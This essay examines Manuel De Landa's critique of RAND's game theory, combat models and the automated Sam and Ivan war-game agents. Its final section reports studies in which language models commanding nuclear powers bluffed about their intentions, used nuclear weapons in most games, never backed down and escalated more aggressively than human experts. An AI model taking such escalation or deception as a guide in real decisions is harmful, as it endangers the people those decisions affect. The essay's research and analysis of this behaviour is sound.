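De Landa uses Axelrod's work to argue that the choice of model can determine the answer in advance. An analyst who models the game as played only once will find that conflict is rational, even though cooperation may emerge when the game is repeated. He thinks RAND's mathematicians chose models that favored conflict, assumed an enemy who was always hostile and left out friction.

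De Landa is mostly right about friction. Paxson did want to include the chance that something would go wrong at each step of a bombing raid, but he could only include accidents that he had thought of and could give a probability. An enemy who learns what you are measuring causes a different kind of problem. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) gives the example of the sensors that American forces placed in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supplies. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, partly because the people on the ground could easily fool the sensors.

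The charge about the hostile enemy fits zero-sum games, where hostility is part of the definition, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players' combined points are six, five or two depending on their choices, so Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Prisoners' Dilemma* correctly calls it a non-zero-sum game. The players need not hate each other, since each defects to get more points. De Landa knows the difference between the two kinds of game. His complaint must be that RAND drew the wrong lesson from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers who invented it had seen Alchian and Williams cooperate in most rounds.

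Axelrod's answer is also less helpful for nuclear war than De Landa needs it to be. In the tournament, the threat of future retaliation depends on both players surviving the first defection. An arms race has many rounds, because each country can respond to the other's latest weapons in its next budget, but a nuclear attack may leave nobody to play the next round.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this harder problem, partly at RAND in the late 1950s. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because the opponents want different things but both want to avoid certain outcomes. Opponents can sometimes coordinate without speaking. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. In a war, a river or the complete non-use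 of nuclear weapons can be a similarly obvious limit for both sides to observe.

Schelling also saw that two governments could start a war neither wanted, simply because each feared the other would strike first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −50 and being struck first −100. If a government thinks an attack has probability p, waiting has an expected value of −100p and striking has a value of −50, so it does better to strike when p is above one half. Now suppose both sides put their missiles in submarines, where a first strike cannot destroy them. Each country is safer when its enemy's missiles are protected too, because striking first would now bring terrible retaliation. If striking first is therefore worth −90, a government does better to wait unless an attack is more than 90 percent likely.

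According to Bousquet, RAND's analysts similarly advised the Air Force to put its missiles in protected silos and keep bombers in the air at all times, so that the Soviet Union could never gain by attacking first. RAND's social science division had little to do with mathematical games and ran political games with human players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) finds a "profoundly complex and nuanced understanding" of nuclear dilemmas in the division's records. De Landa acknowledges this division and contrasts it with the mathematicians.

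So RAND did not overlook cooperation, but Schelling's was a limited kind, between enemies who kept their missiles pointed at each other. De Landa could fairly say that RAND was much better at stabilizing a hostile relationship than at asking whether the hostility was necessary.

### How much did game theory matter?

Historians disagree about whether this mathematics shaped nuclear policy. *American Heritage* calls game theory "the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War". Some scholars connect it with the move from pure retaliation to plans for fighting a nuclear war, which President Jimmy Carter made official policy in 1980. The historian Bruce Kuklick, however, argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that civilian strategists mostly justified what officials already wanted to do.

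American Heritage's account gives the skeptics some support. Williams was enthusiastic about game theory, but he realized that it needed numbers for what each country valued, which mathematicians had no way of finding. So he persuaded RAND to hire economists and social scientists.

One of RAND's most influential early studies, begun in December 1951, did not need game theory. Four analysts examined the effects of the hydrogen bomb by laying circles of damage over maps. They found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Jim Lipp, who had to do the same for a European battlefield, nearly vomited at his results and left the project after three weeks. Bernard Brodie, the strategist in the group, concluded that an exchange of such weapons would be "national suicide". He had already suggested sparing Soviet cities at the start of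 a war so that the United States would have something to bargain with.

Systems analysis had a clearer influence than game theory because McNamara built it into the Pentagon's budgeting. Its calculations decided whether an officer got the bomber he wanted, so he couldn't ignore them as he could a theorem about rational players. De Landa's argument is therefore stronger against Paxson's equation than against von Neumann's theorem.

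### Models built on real battles

De Landa preferred the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired Army colonel and military historian who built his models from the records of real battles. Dupuy gave each weapon a score, added up the scores for each force and adjusted the totals for circumstances such as terrain to get the relative combat power of the two sides. He then compared this with the outcome of the battle, which the Dupuy Institute says he judged by casualties, ground gained and whether each side had accomplished its mission.

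When an army did better than its weapons and position could explain, Dupuy attributed the difference to the quality of its troops, including their leadership, training and morale. He estimated that German units in the Second World War were about 20 percent more effective than the American and British units they fought. This measure includes some of the human side of friction that Lanchester left out. But Dupuy calculated troop quality from the result of the battle, so the figure also includes the effects of luck and any mistakes in his other scores. It is useful only if the same army shows a similar advantage in battles he did not use to calculate it.

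De Landa liked that Dupuy offered rules of thumb rather than eternal laws, but Dupuy seems to have been more ambitious than that. The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* lists his "Timeless Verities of Combat", which he believed he had derived from evidence.

The Persian Gulf War tested combat models publicly. In September 1990 the press reported an official American estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, apparently from Pentagon computer models. Joshua Epstein used his own model to predict between 1,049 and 4,136 American deaths. Dupuy presented a forecast from his model to a Senate committee. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used no combat model and expected fewer than 1,000 Americans to die in combat, largely because he thought the coalition's troops were much better than Iraq's. About 150 Americans died in combat. The Dupuy Institute admits that the quantitative models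 did relatively badly, especially the Pentagon's. Mearsheimer got closest by concentrating on the quality of the troops, the factor that Dupuy had tried to measure, though one war cannot show that judgment is always better than calculation.

In 1991, the year De Landa's book came out, the RAND analysts Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal published *The Base of Sand Problem*. They argued that elaborate combat models rested on poorly tested assumptions about how battles work. Their argument supports much of De Landa's criticism, although they wanted better research into combat, not less modeling.

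In 2016 RAND published a study of a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states, in which Russian forces overran Estonia and Latvia in as little as 60 hours. The analysts had found existing models poorly suited to small forces spread over open country, so they used a board game with hexagons and counters. Some of the game's combat rules still came from Lanchester, which dismayed the Dupuy Institute.

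## War games in which computers replace the human players

Armies ran war games with maps and counters long before RAND did. In 1824 the Prussian lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz published the rules of a Kriegsspiel, or war game. The essay *Games We Play* explains that many earlier war games were elaborate versions of chess, and that Reisswitz wanted one closer to the work Prussian officers did. Two teams wrote orders for troops on a detailed map. An umpire moved the pieces, told each team only what its troops could see and rolled dice to help determine the losses. The dice and the missing information exposed the players to some of what Clausewitz called friction. In the 1870s some German officers found the rules too slow and let experienced umpires decide most results by judgment.

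A game like this needs people to make decisions and people to work out the consequences. RAND eventually wrote programs for both jobs.

### Restraint in the games of the 1950s

RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists both ran political-military games in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, this was mainly because the social scientists' game was much more realistic and engaged the players' emotions. The experience stayed with the players after the game ended.

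De Landa claims that RAND later replaced human players with programs because people would not use nuclear weapons in the games. If he is right, this is the best example in his book, since RAND would have removed human judgment because it was too humane.

The games of the 1950s support only part of the claim. Some players refused to use nuclear weapons, but the mathematicians who used them were also human. If RAND had only wanted players who would launch, it could have invited more mathematicians. RAND did not begin to automate its games until 1980, so any evidence about its motives for doing so has to come from the later program.

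### The nearest known situation

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the United States analyzed nuclear strategy. According to *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar 1985), the board found that human war games included politics and surprises, but nobody could repeat a game with a single change to see what difference it made. Computer simulations were easy to repeat, but they left out how people behave and often did little more than count weapons. The Pentagon wanted a method with the strengths of both, and in April 1980 RAND started work on what became the RAND Strategy Assessment Center.

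RAND researchers decided to automate the entire game. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States. A Scenario Agent decided what other countries would do. A Force Agent did the umpire's work, keeping track of the armies and calculating the results of battles.

The first Red Agent was simple. Davis (1984) explains in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* that it described every situation by its position on fifteen scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. The programmers had stored an action for each of a small number of situations. When a new situation came up, the program found the nearest stored one and used the action for it.

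An invented example with two scales shows the method. Suppose the first scale measures how intense the fighting is and the second how close it is to Soviet territory. The programmers have stored "hold" at (1, 4) and "escalate" at (6, 7), and the new situation is (5, 5). The distances are:

to "hold": √(4² + 1²) = √17 ≈ 4.1

to "escalate": √(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.2

The program escalates. But one unit of intensity has no natural equivalent in units of closeness, so somebody has to decide how much each scale counts. If the programmers triple the second scale, the distances become:

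to "hold": √(4² + 3²) = 5

to "escalate": √(1² + 6²) = √37 ≈ 6.1

The program now holds, although neither the war nor the stored actions have changed. The decision changes once the programmers stretch the second scale by a factor of more than √5 (about 2.2).

Davis, who directed the center, admitted that the scaling was subjective and called the program essentially a black box. An analyst who disagreed with one of its decisions had no line of reasoning to dispute. But in January 1981 the program showed Pentagon officials that a computer could make plausible decisions quickly, and they paid for more work.

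### How Sam and Ivan decided

RAND's later models used rules that people could read. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, describe a family of simulated American leaders, the Sams, and another of Soviet leaders, the Ivans. The researchers wanted several of each because nobody knew how either government would behave in a major war.

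The analyst first wrote a short essay about the leader's aims and temperament. The essay on Ivan K described a leader who was opportunistic and somewhat contemptuous of the United States. He was strongly averse to nuclear war but would fight one if he thought it inevitable. Sam 5 was designed to follow a version of flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting an attack with whatever level of force seemed necessary. If conventional defense failed in Europe, Sam 5 would fire a few nuclear weapons as a warning, in the hope that the Soviet Union would stop.

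The analyst then filled in a checklist. One item was the leader's policy on nuclear weapons, which could range from never using them to treating them like any other weapon. Kahan, Schwabe and Davis (1985), in *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents*, added priorities to settle conflicts between items. Suppose a Sam has promised to defend a region but also opposes using nuclear weapons first. If the promise has the higher priority, he tests a nuclear plan when the region is in serious danger. If the nuclear policy has the higher priority, he tries every workable conventional plan first.

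The analyst used this picture to write many if-then rules. Under one simple rule, an Ivan would treat NATO's mobilization as a warning of conventional war in Europe. Other rules combined details such as losses and the position of the front into broad judgments about how the war was going, how it was likely to go and what could go wrong.

Suppose a war in Europe has reached the stage of a few nuclear strikes meant as a warning. One of the prototype Ivans would go through these steps:

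1. He assesses the situation and revises his beliefs about Sam in light of what Sam has done so far.
2. He decides how far to escalate. If he has met his goals, he ends the war. If he is making progress, with good prospects and low risks, he looks first for a plan that keeps nuclear use limited. General use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe is his second choice.
3. He sets military objectives and picks a war plan from a list that human analysts have prepared. RAND's researchers thought that inventing a sensible plan was far beyond the artificial intelligence of the time.
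4. He fills in the details, including which commanders may use nuclear weapons. In one example, Ivan gives this authority to his global command and to the commander facing central Europe, but to nobody else.
5. He tests the plan in a look-ahead, a game inside the game. If it fails, he tries other strategies, then other objectives and finally another level of escalation. If nothing works, the program alerts a human operator.

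For the look-ahead, the computer saved a copy of the current situation, played the war forward, recorded the result and returned to the saved situation. In this inner game Ivan played against Sam as he believed him to be, who might be much more timid or aggressive than the real Sam. Shukiar notes that an Ivan could learn from Sam's behavior but could also overreact to it and form too extreme a picture of him.

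Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, considered such mistakes crucial to understanding escalation. They also wanted the agents to have incomplete information and to receive some of it late. De Landa's complaint that RAND's mathematicians left out friction is therefore less fair to this program. Davis and colleagues also warned that a leader who always plans for the worst-case enemy, as the minimax rule would recommend, can end up paralyzed.

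### Did RAND want players who would launch?

RAND's reports give several reasons for replacing human teams. Davis and Winnefeld called human games slow, undisciplined and impossible to reproduce, and complained that each one covered a single scenario. After one game, nobody could tell how it would have ended with a different person as president. Replaying it with the same team helped little, because the players remembered what had happened. Few specialists could play the Soviet leadership convincingly. The reports do not give a refusal to use nuclear weapons as a reason for replacing human players.

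RAND might not have advertised a wish to get rid of squeamish players, so what it built is better evidence than its stated aims. Shukiar mentions a possible Sam that avoids nuclear war at all costs, which would be an odd choice if the program was meant to remove that attitude. Davis and colleagues also planned for scenarios that ended "without cataclysmic warfare", and their rules let an Ivan stop after achieving only some of its goals.

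RAND also kept some people in its games. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, describe a system that could automate any or all of the players, but they found it hard to decide how best to combine people and machines. Most of the research used at least one human player. People could step in at every level of command, and the researchers expected them to overrule, and even laugh at, the models' sillier decisions.

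RAND's own account of its experiments gives De Landa more support. The test games of 1982 started with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia and ended with intercontinental nuclear war. The center then focused on the most extreme conflicts, including prolonged nuclear war. Researchers can't learn much about a prolonged nuclear war from players who always make peace first. RAND's researchers also said they wanted to control how the Red side behaved, so that American teams would face particular threats.

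A weaker version of De Landa's claim therefore holds up. RAND wanted to choose how willing each player was to escalate. Human players have their own reluctance to escalate, but the analyst could set how reluctant a Sam program was.

The models also lacked the emotional involvement that had restrained the social scientists in the 1950s. Davis and colleagues deliberately left out the personal political pressures on leaders, although they thought such pressures could dominate decisions in ordinary crises. Kahan and colleagues admitted that a leader's health or hours of sleep might matter as much as anything on their checklist, and did not claim their models could reliably predict behavior.

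Some of the assumptions came from the Cold War. In most of the prototype work, the war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. Davis and colleagues remarked that Soviet writers used similar scenarios in which the United States was the aggressor. The choice of scenario gives some support to De Landa's suspicion that RAND took the enemy's hostility for granted.

The lack of experts was a more basic problem. As Davis pointed out, no one had fought a nuclear war or even a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. One reviewer thought Ivan K was "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the United States would meet in a crisis. Others found Ivan K very realistic. RAND responded to this disagreement by building more versions of Ivan.

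De Landa's fear that programs would replace the specialists assumes that the specialists had tested knowledge to collect, and in this case they had hardly any. That lack would make it more dangerous to put Sam in charge of anything, because a guess written as a rule looks as precise as a fact. RAND's researchers reasonably defended written rules as a way to let people find the guesses and argue about them. In the 1988 talk *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) said that the discipline of modeling flexible response could change basic ideas about how wars escalate and de-escalate.

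The defense works only if people treat the models as aids to thinking, which is how RAND publicly described them. RAND's *Sam and Ivan*, a reply to an article in Jane's Defence Weekly of February 6, 1988, has the subtitle "Automated Agents for Analytic War Gaming". As of April 1986, the models of national leaders had not yet contributed to any applied study, let alone to a decision in a real crisis.

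### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Large language models can now play national leaders without anyone writing rules for them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

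In each turn, a model assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the RAND strategist Herman Kahn. The models received only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

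Payne also added friction by having the computer occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized attack. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told, so its opponent had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

Fear of using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. The history professor Joe Campo, in his podcast *Harvest of Mars*, gives the widely repeated figure that they used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. All-out strategic attacks were rare, so most of this use must have been more limited. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the violence.

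These results seem to fit De Landa's claim very well, since programs crossed a line that he says people refuse to cross, but the scenarios may explain much of this behavior. In some scenarios, a leader who backed down risked losing one ally after another. In others, the leader's regime was at stake or a deadline was approaching. Every game also had a winner, and a player who is about to lose at the deadline has little reason to hold back, as in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

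The effect of deadlines was large, as the wins in games between different models show:

| | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had unlimited time but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline threatened it with defeat, so anyone who saw only one kind of game would have badly misjudged it.

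The scenarios can't fully explain the results, because the models reacted to them differently. Deadlines helped GPT-5.2 and hurt Claude. In earlier work, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that models from the same three companies had distinct styles in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But with only a few games of each kind, the exact differences in the table could easily be partly due to luck.

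It is also harder to find out why a language model escalated than why Ivan did. An analyst could trace Ivan's decision to a rule and then change that rule. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as survive from the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. This makes their play far less opaque than the first Red Agent's, but a model may write a convincing explanation that had little to do with its choice.

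The most important gap is that no people played these games, so nobody knows whether people would have been more careful. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the two more directly by giving language models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This comparison is better evidence for De Landa's suspicion than anything in RAND's reports on Sam and Ivan, although a model can be more aggressive without using nuclear weapons. The experts' restraint may also have depended on the setup, as players' restraint did at RAND in the 1950s, when those who felt most involved in the crisis were the ones who held back.
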